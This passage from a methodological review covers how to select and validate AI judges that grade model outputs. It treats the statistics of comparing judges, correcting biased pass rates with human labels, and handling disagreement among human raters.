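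Qwen3.8-27B was also one of the 18 models in the benchmark, so it graded its own answers, and the 997 labels do not rule out that it favours them. Hisada and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as a second grader on nine models. The average effect of adapting the criteria to Japan was almost the same with both graders (0.035 and 0.036), so that finding does not depend on which of the two was used.

Price can decide the choice when several graders agree with people about equally. The company Surge AI tests coding agents on 60 tasks with 1,287 criteria in total, and its grader reads the agent's work and runs the code. Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026) report in *sudo L7* that they chose GPT-6 Sol after an internal comparison, which included human labels, found it on a par with leading graders at a much lower price. They publish agreement figures for three other candidates, each of which matched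 a software engineer on 85–86% of verdicts, about as often as two engineers matched each other. They don't publish a figure for GPT-6 Sol, so readers can't check how closely it agreed with people.

Developers more often check a single grader than compare several. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't), compared its grader with the majority verdict of human annotators on 299 examples. The grader caught all 131 responses that the majority considered inappropriately agreeable, but also flagged some that the majority had accepted, so it would overstate how common sycophancy is. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, compares its automated grader's agreement with human experts to the experts' agreement with one another. Checks like these show whether a grader is good enough for a purpose, but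 not whether a different prompt or model would have been better.

Some safety researchers want developers to report such checks routinely. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons, asks developers to name the grading model and state whether they validated it against people, against another automated grader or not at all. If they used human graders, they should report their number and qualifications, the level of agreement, and whether the comparison covered all the test items. A developer could do all this without disclosing how many automated graders or prompts it had tried first.

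### Effects that recur and effects that depend on the model

The choice of model had the largest effect in most of these comparisons, but no model is best under all settings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten models with three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales (120 configurations) on about 500 sentences each for sentiment and toxicity. Ten people had rated each sentence for sentiment and fifteen for toxicity. Across the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, five different models came first for sentiment and six for toxicity. GLM-5.3 came first on toxicity under four combinations and ninth under two others. Many of these models were nearly tied, so small changes could reorder them, but the result is still a reason not to choose a model under one prompt and then use it under another. Similarly, the best rise time for loudness meters depended on the frequency filter.

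Lowering the temperature consistently makes judges more repeatable, but in recent models it has little effect on their agreement with people. In the Tencent comparison, setting it to 0 at high reasoning effort raised the self-consistency of both Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 3.5 points, but changed their accuracy by no more than half a point. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tried temperatures from 0.1 to 1 on a Llama and a Gemini model and also found little change in agreement. Salinas and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced agreement, but they tested older and mostly smaller models.

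Repeating a judgement with the same model adds little. A majority vote over three runs improved accuracy by at most 0.42 points for any of the eleven configurations at Tencent, because the runs mostly made the same mistakes. Averaging ratings from three different models helped much more. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that it reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment, since one model's tendency to rate high can offset another's to rate low.

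The effect of reasoning effort varies in both size and direction:

| Judge | Measure | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (LifeSearch) | Accuracy | 78.6% (off) | 81.4% (high) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (LifeSearch) | Accuracy | 84.3% (low) | 83.5% (high) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Kochelka and colleagues), held-out labels | Weighted kappa | 0.750 (low) | 0.739 (high) |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Hisada and colleagues) | Balanced F1 | 0.851 (off) | 0.825 (medium) |
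| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Hisada and colleagues) | Balanced F1 | 0.824 (off) | 0.820 (low) |

Reasoning clearly helped when judges had to check long research reports for specific facts. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also gained 3.4 and 6.8 points on this task with reasoning turned on, although the temperature changed at the same time. Hisada and colleagues conclude that graders without reasoning did consistently better on medical criteria, but the conclusion is based on two models, and for one of them the difference is only 0.004. Raising reasoning effort from low to high made little difference anywhere, so low effort is a reasonable default to check against a small set of human labels.

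Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found no significant effect of reasoning effort when judges compared answers to 600 difficult questions with the known correct answers. Their accuracy figures are somewhat circular, because the reference verdict was the judges' own majority verdict wherever at least 90% of the configurations agreed. But their count of changed verdicts doesn't depend on those references. Switching between low and medium effort changed 2.0% of verdicts, and switching models changed 4.1%. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, switching effort changed 13.5% of verdicts and switching models changed 36.5%.

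Detailed prompts made nine of the ten judge models stricter on the same 600 answers. Accepted wrong answers made up 81% of the judges' errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest, while overall accuracy hardly changed. A team that chose its prompt by match rate alone would see almost no difference between the two, although the shortest lets through many more wrong answers. For toxicity ratings, longer prompts improved agreement with people, mostly by correcting a problem with one of the scales.

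That scale ran from −3 to 3, and judges using it rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average after the researchers converted the scores to a seven-point scale. They suggest that models treated 0 as "neutral" rather than as halfway to extremely toxic. Scales from 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 gave slightly smaller errors than the seven-point ones, whereas *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* found the best agreement on a scale from 0 to 5. The best scale also depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three judges of sentiment on the seven-point scales but ranked between eighth and tenth on the scale from 0 to 100.

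Adding one line to the prompt can help or harm, depending on the model. Kochelka and colleagues told their judges whether each input was true, false or invented. DeepSeek became more lenient, and its kappa with people fell from 0.592 to 0.499. Kimi's fell from 0.717 to 0.709, less than the drop to 0.696 when the team reran the original prompt.

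## Studies of selection error from few labels, chance agreement and changed data

Several of these searches ended almost in a tie. For the Tencent benchmark, the top configuration matched human judgements on just one more criterion out of 402 than the second. A different sample of items could easily reverse a lead this small, so judging whether one configuration is better requires knowing how much match rates vary by chance.

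### The standard error of a lead

If a judge matches the human label on a share p of n items, the standard error of that match rate (the typical size of its chance error) is

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

If a judge matches human judgements on 85% of 400 items, its match rate has a standard error of 1.8 points. With unlimited similar items, the rate would probably be between 81% and 89%.

When two judges grade the same items, the items that both get right or both get wrong tell us nothing about which is better. Let b be the number of items on which only judge A matches the human, and c the number on which only judge B does. A's lead is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

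SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

Suppose the judges differ in correctness on 40 of 400 items, with A right on 24 and B on 16. A leads by 8 items, or 2 points, with a standard error of √39.84/400 = 1.6 points, so the lead is only about 1.3 standard errors. If the judges were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 27% of the time. The team would need about 1,000 labelled items for a 2-point lead to reach two standard errors at the same rate of disagreement.

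Far fewer labels are enough to detect large differences. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared an AI judge with a baseline on 150 human-labelled citations. Only the judge was right on 57 citations, and only the baseline on 21. If the two methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about once in 18,000 tries.

In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, the two judges disagreed on 252 of the 3,000 responses, and the human sided with DeepSeek's model on about three in five of those. Its lead of 1.4 points in agreement with the human was therefore about 2.6 standard errors, the same as labelling all 3,000 responses would have given.

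### The winner's inflated score

Trying more configurations makes it more likely that the winner came first by luck. Suppose ten configurations are equally good, and their measured match rates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 2 points. The largest of the ten errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the winner will look about 3 points better than it is, on average.

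| Equally good judges compared | Average inflation of the winner's match rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |

In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because judges tend to fail on the same items. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models repeated 73 of 84 errors that a specialised grading model had made with high confidence. If a sample happens to contain many items that all the judges get wrong, every match rate falls without giving any judge an advantage. For ten equally good judges, any two of which differ in correctness on 40 of 400 items, the winner's inflation is 1.54 × 1.6/√2 = 1.7 points.

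If one of the ten judges really is 2 points better than the other nine, with the same rate of disagreement, it will come first about 61% of the time with 400 labels and about 31% of the time with 100. Choosing another judge lowers agreement by only 2 points, so a wrong choice among nearly equal judges does little harm. Reporting the winner's score as its accuracy can do more harm, because readers will then trust the judge too much.

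Testing the winner on held-out labels solves that problem, since its luck on the first set does not carry over to the second. Such a test showed the 0.2 fall in DeepSeek's kappa after Kochelka and colleagues tuned a prompt on 540 texts. But held-out labels don't protect against choosing by the wrong measure. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* split 515 tasks into random halves 1,000 times, each time choosing among 32 judge configurations on one half and testing the choice on the other.

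| Chosen for | Configuration chosen | Share of splits |
|---|---|---|
| Putting pairs in the workers' order | Model fine-tuned to rank lists | 88% |
| Matching the workers' acceptance rate | Model fine-tuned to reason by analogy | 99% |
| Smallest average bias | GPT-OSS, scoring one item at a time | 100% |

The same configuration nearly always won on a given measure, but each measure had a different winner. When the judge was chosen by pair order, its acceptance rate differed from the workers' by an average of 10.5 points on the other half. The researchers treat the experiment as descriptive because they had already seen how all 32 configurations did on these tasks, but it still shows that more labels would not have settled which judge to use.

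### Several labels from one document

The standard errors above assume that each label is a separate piece of evidence. Often it isn't. If a judge misreads a long report, it may get several criteria wrong at once. When each document supplies m labels, and the judge's errors within a document have a correlation of ρ, the labels are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The Tencent team's 402 criteria came from 20 reports, about 20 from each. If ρ were just 0.1, they would be worth about 138 independent labels, and the standard error of a match rate would be 1.7 times as large as the simple formula gives.

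A cluster bootstrap allows for this without an estimate of ρ. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used one for a judge that made several checks on each of 135 submissions. The method draws 135 submissions at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all the checks from each, and recalculates kappa. The spread of kappa over many such draws gives the interval. The same method can give an interval for the difference between two judges' kappas.

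### Sparse overlap and very small label sets

Comparing a judge with a typical human rater requires items that at least two people have labelled. *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026) addresses the case where few such items exist. If two people have both labelled only 5% of 400 items, they can be compared on only 20. If they match on 16 of those, their match rate is 80% with a standard error of 9 points. A judge that matches people 70% of the time could then be much worse than a human rater or slightly better.

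On a fixed budget, having more than one rater label the same item means fewer items get labelled. For choosing between automated judges, it is usually better to use each label on a new item, because extra items reduce chance error faster than second labels do. Estimating how reliable the raters are requires second labels, so a team that wants to do both has to divide its budget.

Sometimes there is no overlap and hardly any data. IBM needed a judge for explanations of programs in COBOL, an old business language that few people still know well. Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, describe the method they developed for this, SparseAlign. Six models had each explained the same 25 pieces of code, and seven experts had scored the explanations from 1 to 7, with each expert taking different pieces. The method compares rankings of the six models:

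1. Average each model's human scores, and treat models as tied if their averages are within a sixth of the typical standard deviation, which was 0.23 here.
2. Break ties by a vote in which each expert counts in proportion to the number of pieces scored. The margin of the vote is the confidence in that order. Two models that both averaged 5.08 split the vote 0.56 to 0.44, for a confidence of 0.12.
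3. Penalise a judge for each pair of models that it puts in a different order from the experts, weighted by confidence. Pairs that were never tied get a confidence of 1.
4. Average this penalty with the typical gap between the judge's and the experts' scores, and subtract the result from 1.

| Judge | Alignment | Ranking penalty | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
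| Llama 3 405B | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Human scores with small random changes | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Random scores | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

The two simulated judges in the bottom rows provide reference points for the scale. Both Llama judges are clearly better than random, but the choice between them is much less certain because it depends on the weight given to each penalty. Llama 3 would win if the ranking penalty counted for less than a third of the total.

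The method also relies too heavily on the human ranking. SparseAlign requires a gap of only a sixth of the standard deviation to treat two averages as different, but with 25 scores per model, the standard error of each average is a fifth of the standard deviation. For example, it treats an average of 4.52 as certainly better than one of 4.20, although the gap of 0.32 has a standard error of about 0.39. Changing a tenth of the human scores by one point produced a ranking penalty equivalent to about three of the 15 pairs. SparseAlign can therefore rule out a very bad judge on such data, but 25 items are too few for fine distinctions between good judges, whatever the formula.

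### Chance agreement and the 21-judge study

A high rate of agreement with people may reflect little skill when one verdict is rare. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models could replace people in checking BLiMP, a collection of paired sentences of which one should be grammatical and the other not. The human majority judged 5.5% of the pairs flawed. The models matched that majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, and a panel of five people matched it on 93.4%, but a program that approved every pair would have matched it on 94.5%. The models found 9% to 20% of the flawed pairs, while a single person found 47%.

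In the largest comparison of this kind, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labelled with experts' preferences, JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct verdicts, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. All the judges ran at temperature 0 with the same prompt, and reasoning was turned off or kept short where possible.

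The table shows six of the judges, with their ranks among all 21 in brackets. Repeatability is the agreement between repeated runs on MT-Bench. Position bias is how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half when the judge sees every pair in both orders.

| Judge | MT-Bench match rate | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa | Repeatability | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
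| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.825 | 0.437 (14) | 0.578 (12) | 0.817 (13) | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.828 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) | 0.888 | 0.020 |
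| Qwen 3 8B | 0.810 | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) | 0.992 | 0.192 |

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33 to 41 points below its match rate. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, explains only a small part of this gap. If the three verdicts were equally common, correcting a match rate of 0.849 for chance would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.77, but the actual kappa was 0.511. Much of the gap probably comes from comparisons that people called a tie, which the match rate leaves out and kappa apparently includes. A high match rate still calls for caution, because "85% agreement" on this benchmark describes only the comparisons on which people had a clear preference.

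Judges' rankings changed a great deal between benchmarks. The abstract gives the largest move as 14 places, but in the full results Llama 3.3 70B drops 15, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Part of this instability is chance. All 21 judges fall within 13.5 points of kappa on MT-Bench, so judges next to each other in the ranking are less than a point apart on average, and the study gives no confidence intervals. But Llama's kappa on JudgeBench is 0.283, far below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.841, and 350 items are enough to establish a difference that large. Llama more likely dropped because the benchmarks measure different skills. Someone who chose it for its agreement with people's preferences would have had a poor judge of whether an answer is correct.

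Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of any judge tested for it, and also the worst position bias. A judge that favours the same position every time will repeat its verdicts almost perfectly. Position bias can be worse on harder items. Swapping the order of the answers changed Llama 3.3 70B's verdict on 8% of MT-Bench items and 25% of the harder JudgeBench items, whereas it changed Claude Opus 4.6's verdict on 4% and 2%. A check on easy items may therefore miss position bias.

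Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before anyone uses a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa, or a similar measure that corrects for chance, next to any match rate, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with stored responses turned off so that each run is new.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
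5. If repeatability is above 0.95, make sure that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These checks would catch most of the failures in the study. But they don't guard against a prompt scoring well by luck, because they require neither confidence intervals nor held-out labels. Someone could try a hundred prompts, run all five checks on the best one and still report an inflated kappa.

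### New data for an old judge

A judge's accuracy can also change when the data does. The study of fake citations tested a checking system that combined an automatic verifier with an AI judge. The system was 96% accurate on text from a pilot run, but 71.9% accurate on a later set of citations. The second test was also stricter, because the people labelling the citations could no longer see the system's evidence, so the fall isn't due to new data alone.

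The system was least accurate on citations that the verifier had accepted and the judge had never examined, getting only 12 out of 20 right. The judge was not mainly at fault, since it was right 43 times out of 45 when it overruled the verifier and accepted a citation as real. An overall accuracy figure would not have shown which part of the system needed fixing.

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) reports more encouraging results with small samples. It studies judges used to test methods for estimating how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. In the settings it covers, a fairly small number of human labels was enough to tell the judges apart, which is consistent with the formulas above if the judges differ widely. But the paper calls it a gamble to reuse a judge from published work in a different setting. It recommends validating the judge on the final result it will help produce,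 such as a ranking of methods, as well as on single verdicts.

### Correcting a measured pass rate

Even the best available judge makes mistakes, and grading more answers does not correct the error they cause in its pass rate. The mistakes also differ between judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that switching models could change a judge's leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, though accuracy seldom changed much.

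Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating the judge's two error rates on labelled answers and using them to correct its pass rate. Let q₁ be the share of correct answers that the judge passes, q₀ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, and θ the true share of correct answers. With these symbols, the formula that Collot and colleagues used for violation rates gives an expected pass rate of

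p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, so that J is 0.6. If it passes 60% of a model's answers, the corrected figure is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.6 = 50%. The size and direction of the error depend on how good the model is:

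| True share correct | Judge's expected pass rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

This judge overrates weak models and underrates very strong ones. In Collot and colleagues' algebra, a judge multiplies the true differences between models by J, which can be far below 0.6. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested 14 language models as judges of feedback on faulty programs. They often passed more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. With rates of 96% and 25%, J is 0.21, so a true difference of 20 points between two models would appear as about 4.

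The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty. If the judge grades n answers, and the error rates come from m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect labelled answers, then approximately

SE² = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Dividing by J² makes the corrected estimate much less precise when the judge is weak. In the example, with 1,000 graded answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the standard error is 5.2 points. If those 200 labelled answers were a random sample of the same model's output, their pass rate would have a standard error of only 3.5 points, so the team could get a better estimate by ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues show that a sufficiently accurate judge improves on human labels alone, but none of the judges they evaluated on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough.

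Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It starts with the human pass rate on the labelled sample, then adjusts it according to whether the judge finds the other answers better or worse than that sample:

θ = (human pass rate, labelled answers) + λ × (judge's pass rate, other answers − judge's pass rate, labelled answers)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones, and falls towards zero if the two are unrelated. In the example, the best weight is about 0.52. If people pass 52% of the labelled answers, and the judge passes 63% of those and 60% of the unlabelled ones, the estimated human pass rate is 52 − 0.52 × (63 − 60) = 50.4%.

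| Estimate | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate on 1,000 answers | 10 points too high | 1.5 points |
| 200 human labels alone | None | 3.5 points |
| Pass rate corrected by error rates | Little or none | 5.2 points |
| Prediction-powered estimate | Little or none | 2.9 points |

Both corrections treat the human labels as the truth, so any bias that the raters share stays in the result.

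How the labels are spread across questions also matters. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) compared two sets of answers to 179 questions, and its judge put one set 10.0 points ahead on coverage. The prediction-powered estimate was 15.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 33.0. The interval is wide because experts had labelled only two of the 88 questions on which the judge found no difference, too few to show reliably whether it had missed real differences there.

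AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the group behind *Beyond Consensus*, applies the same principle in a regression that learns each judge's bias from human labels. The regression's largest error fell sharply with more labelled data. Even with very little, the regression did better than every method that combined the judges' votes, an approach that helps little when nearly all the judges are too lenient.

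### When compared models share one correction

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every new model would save a lot of labelling. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the new model is much better or worse than the old one, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits set for a task, did not rely on that assumption. Its judge had done well on an existing labelled collection, but the team had used that collection during development, so they had an expert label 100 new cases from their own runs. The judge caught all 36 violations and, after weighting, cleared 90.5% of the acceptable cases, and the team used these rates in their correction. However, a judge that misses 5% of violations would still catch 36 in a row about one time in six.

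Reusing a judge's error rates across models is riskiest when the aim is to compare those models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The shared correction used the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers for both models. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

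| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Shared correction | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Separate corrections | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind. The judge had passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's, which had already reversed the raw comparison. Sharing the error rates then made the mistake bigger. When both models have the same q₀ and q₁, the rest of the formula cancels and the corrected difference is simply

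θ_A − θ_B = (p_A − p_B) / J

For any judge better than chance, dividing by J makes the difference larger but never changes its sign, so a shared correction can't fix a difference that has the wrong sign. Here the correction divided −12.7 by about 0.38.

Separate corrections avoided the confident error, but they needed twice as many labels and gave an interval too wide to use in biology, where the judge's J for Gemma was only 0.09. The prediction-powered estimate correctly identified the better model with no more labels than the shared correction, although it overstated that model's lead. This is a hard test because the judge graded reasoning while the truth depended on the final answer, and a model can reach the right answer by poor reasoning. The models compared were also small. Even so, a judge that finds one model's style harder to follow could cause the same problem elsewhere.

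Fiedler suggests checking J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before applying the same correction to both. In biology the difference was 0.29, with an interval well away from zero, which was a clear warning against a shared correction. In mathematics the interval included zero, yet the shared correction still wrongly put Gemma significantly behind. The check can give reason to reject a shared correction, but passing it doesn't show that the correction is safe, especially when the models are close.

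A comparison can also be right by chance. On law questions, the same judge overstated each model's accuracy by about 39 points. These errors cancelled, so the raw difference between the models was 2.5 points, close to the true 2.6, and the comparison alone would have made the judge look excellent. Fiedler advises reporting q₀, q₁ and J for every model with confidence intervals, stating whether the models share labels, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models.

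## Studies of disagreement among human raters

Corrections for an automated judge's errors treat the human labels as correct, which is hard to defend when the raters disagree. A low kappa between two raters does not show why they disagree, and each cause has a different remedy.

| Cause | Typical sign | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The same rater gives a different answer on another day | More ratings per item, checks on attention |
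| Lack of expertise | Novices disagree with experts, who mostly agree with each other | Better qualified or better trained raters |
| Unclear instructions | Raters are answering different questions | Rewriting the instructions |
| More than one defensible rating | Careful experts with clear instructions still disagree | Recording every answer that a rater finds reasonable |

Only errors from carelessness behave like the random error in the attenuation formula, which averages out as raters are added. Novices may all miss the same mistake, as the crowd workers who undervalued free translations seem to have done. If half of the raters take "helpful" to mean correct and half take it to mean polite, their average score doesn't measure either quality.

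Researchers can address the first two causes before collecting any labels. For *Judge's Verdict*, Nvidia hired graduates with relevant knowledge, showed them model examples and required them to reach 80% accuracy in a 350-task trial before their ratings counted. The average kappa between these raters was 0.80, which is high for judgements of written answers. Their task was also fairly well defined, since they compared each answer with a reference.

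Training helps less when the item leaves room for doubt. A rater who must decide whether a remark is toxic may not know who said it to whom, or the instructions may never define "toxic". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call the missing context "ambiguity" and the missing definition "vagueness". Either can make two answers seem right to the same careful rater.

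### Splitting the items by human consensus

An average over all items can hide how a judge does on the items that people find clear. Elangovan and colleagues therefore sorted items by how far their raters agreed, and compared the judge with people separately in each group. They used four public collections:

- SNLI and MNLI, with about 10,000 items each. Five people per item had decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.
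- SummEval, with 1,600 summaries. Three experts had scored each from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.
- MT-Bench, from which they took only the comparisons of chatbot answers that at least three people had rated.

The judges were models from 2023 and 2024. For most of them, the researchers drew 20 verdicts per item and took the most common one. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but allows any number of raters. The table shows the results for Claude 3 Sonnet on one half of MNLI.

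| Items | Share of items | Alpha between people | Alpha between judge and human majority | Judge's match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three of five agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Over all items, the judge seems to agree with people as well as people agree with each other. But on the clearest items, it gave a different answer from all five people 11% of the time. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the apparent equality is largely an illusion caused by the contested items.

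The judge's advantage on contested items comes from a difference in how agreement is measured. People are compared with each other in pairs, and when three choose one answer and two choose another, only 4 of the 10 possible pairs match. The judge is compared with the majority, which it matched 61% of the time. That is about as well as a randomly chosen rater, who would be in the majority on 60% of these items.

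A program that guesses can look good on items that people disagree about. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, their match rate on it is zero, while a coin toss matches each of them half of the time. On questions where they agree, their match rate is 100% and the coin's is still 50%. In a sample where people disagree on 60% of the questions, their match rate is 40%, so the coin seems to do better at 50%. Elangovan and colleagues showed the same effect in a simulation with a random labeller. For yes-or-no questions, the effect mostly requires a sample selected for disagreement, because two people who are each right more than half of the time, and who err independently, also match more than half of the time.

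The 1.00 for the clearest items also results from the selection, since the researchers put an item in that group only if all five people agreed. A fairer test leaves one rater out, keeps the items on which the other four agree, and checks how often the fifth agrees with them. This can be calculated from the table. The other four agree on all of the unanimous items and on one in five of those with one dissenter, which makes 63% of the total. The fifth person agrees with them on 0.58/0.63 = 92% of these items, and the judge does on about 88%, so the judge is behind by 4 points instead of 11.

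Splitting SummEval by how much the experts agreed revealed a problem with how Mistral Large 2 used the scale. On coherence, its alpha with the experts' median score was 0.49, close to the 0.55 between experts. Its alpha was 0.55 on summaries where all three experts gave different scores, but only 0.35 where all three gave the same score. Its rank correlation did not fall in the same way, so it still ranked the unanimous summaries in roughly the right order. The likely reason for the low alpha is that the model never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, while the experts' median was 5 for about a quarter of the summaries. People agree most at the ends of a scale, so a judge that rarely gives extreme scores loses the most agreement on the items where human consensus is strongest.

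The choice of human reference can also change which judge looks best on contested items. For relevance, on summaries that all three experts scored differently, Mistral Large 2 had the highest rank correlation with the median score (0.42, against 0.36 for Claude 3 Sonnet). With a single expert's scores as the reference, Claude 3 Sonnet was ahead, at 0.22 to 0.19. These gaps are too small, with about 300 summaries, to establish which judge is better. A team that collects only one rating per item could not tell whether its choice of judge depended on which expert it asked.

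For tasks in which opinions naturally vary, Elangovan and colleagues propose comparing whole distributions of ratings. They group the items by their median human score, then compare the spread of human ratings in each group (P) with the spread of the judge's ratings (M), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/Q) + ½ Σ M log₂(M/Q), where Q = (P + M)/2

The sums run over the points of the scale, and the result ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If people give a group of summaries 20% threes, 60% fours and 20% fives, and the judge gives them all a four, the divergence is 0.24. A match rate would count this judge as right whenever its rating matched the median human rating, whereas the divergence penalises it for showing none of the variation among people. However, the divergence would not detect a judge that gave the right proportions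 of threes and fives in each group but gave them to the wrong summaries, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting it together with the agreement on unanimous items.

### When raters may give only one answer

Guerdan and colleagues argue that a rater's single answer can be misleading even when the rater makes no error. Most rating tasks force a choice, so someone who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable must pick one. They propose instead letting raters mark every answer that could reasonably apply, and they call the marked answers a response set.

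Take a remark that 20% of raters consider clearly toxic and 50% consider clearly acceptable, while 30% find both answers reasonable. If the undecided raters split evenly when forced to choose, the results are:

| Question format | "Toxic" | "Not toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| One answer only | 35% | 65% |
| Every reasonable answer | 50% | 80% |

A website that wants to remove anything half of its raters could reasonably call toxic should remove this remark, but the forced answers suggest leaving it up. The forced answers also can't show that anyone was undecided, because a group in which 35% of people firmly said "toxic" and 65% firmly said "not toxic" would produce the same first row. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can be recovered from forced answers only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers fit, such as to choose "maybe".

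This affects the choice of a judge because judges and people may resolve doubtful cases differently. A judge that assesses the remark exactly as these raters do, but calls every doubtful case toxic, would answer "toxic" 50% of the time to their 35%, which would lower its agreement with them. Another judge could assess the remark differently and still answer "toxic" 35% of the time.

To measure such habits, the researchers asked each judge the same questions in both formats. They estimated how often a judge that gave the negative answer when forced to choose one would also have marked the positive answer as reasonable. This share is 15/65, or 23%, for the raters in the example. For judgements of summary fluency, it ranged from about 10% to 53% across judges.

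They then tested how well judges selected by the usual forced-choice agreement perform in two uses. One was filtering, in which the judge decides which outputs to block. The other was estimating how common a property is, such as the share of a model's answers that are toxic. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, the judge selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than the one selected by agreement on response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced-choice agreement on toxicity ratings, but its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh.

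Those percentages are worst cases from simulated raters. The public collections contain only forced answers, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often human raters had been undecided. They varied this share over the range they had measured in the judges and assumed it was the same for every item in a task. When raters were rarely undecided, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the full distribution of human answers with the judge's, did almost as well as response sets. It fell clearly behind only when at least 20% to 30% of the negative answers came from undecided raters. Selecting by match rate or kappa led to worse judges even below that level. Forced answers do lose information, but how much this matters for real raters is still uncertain.

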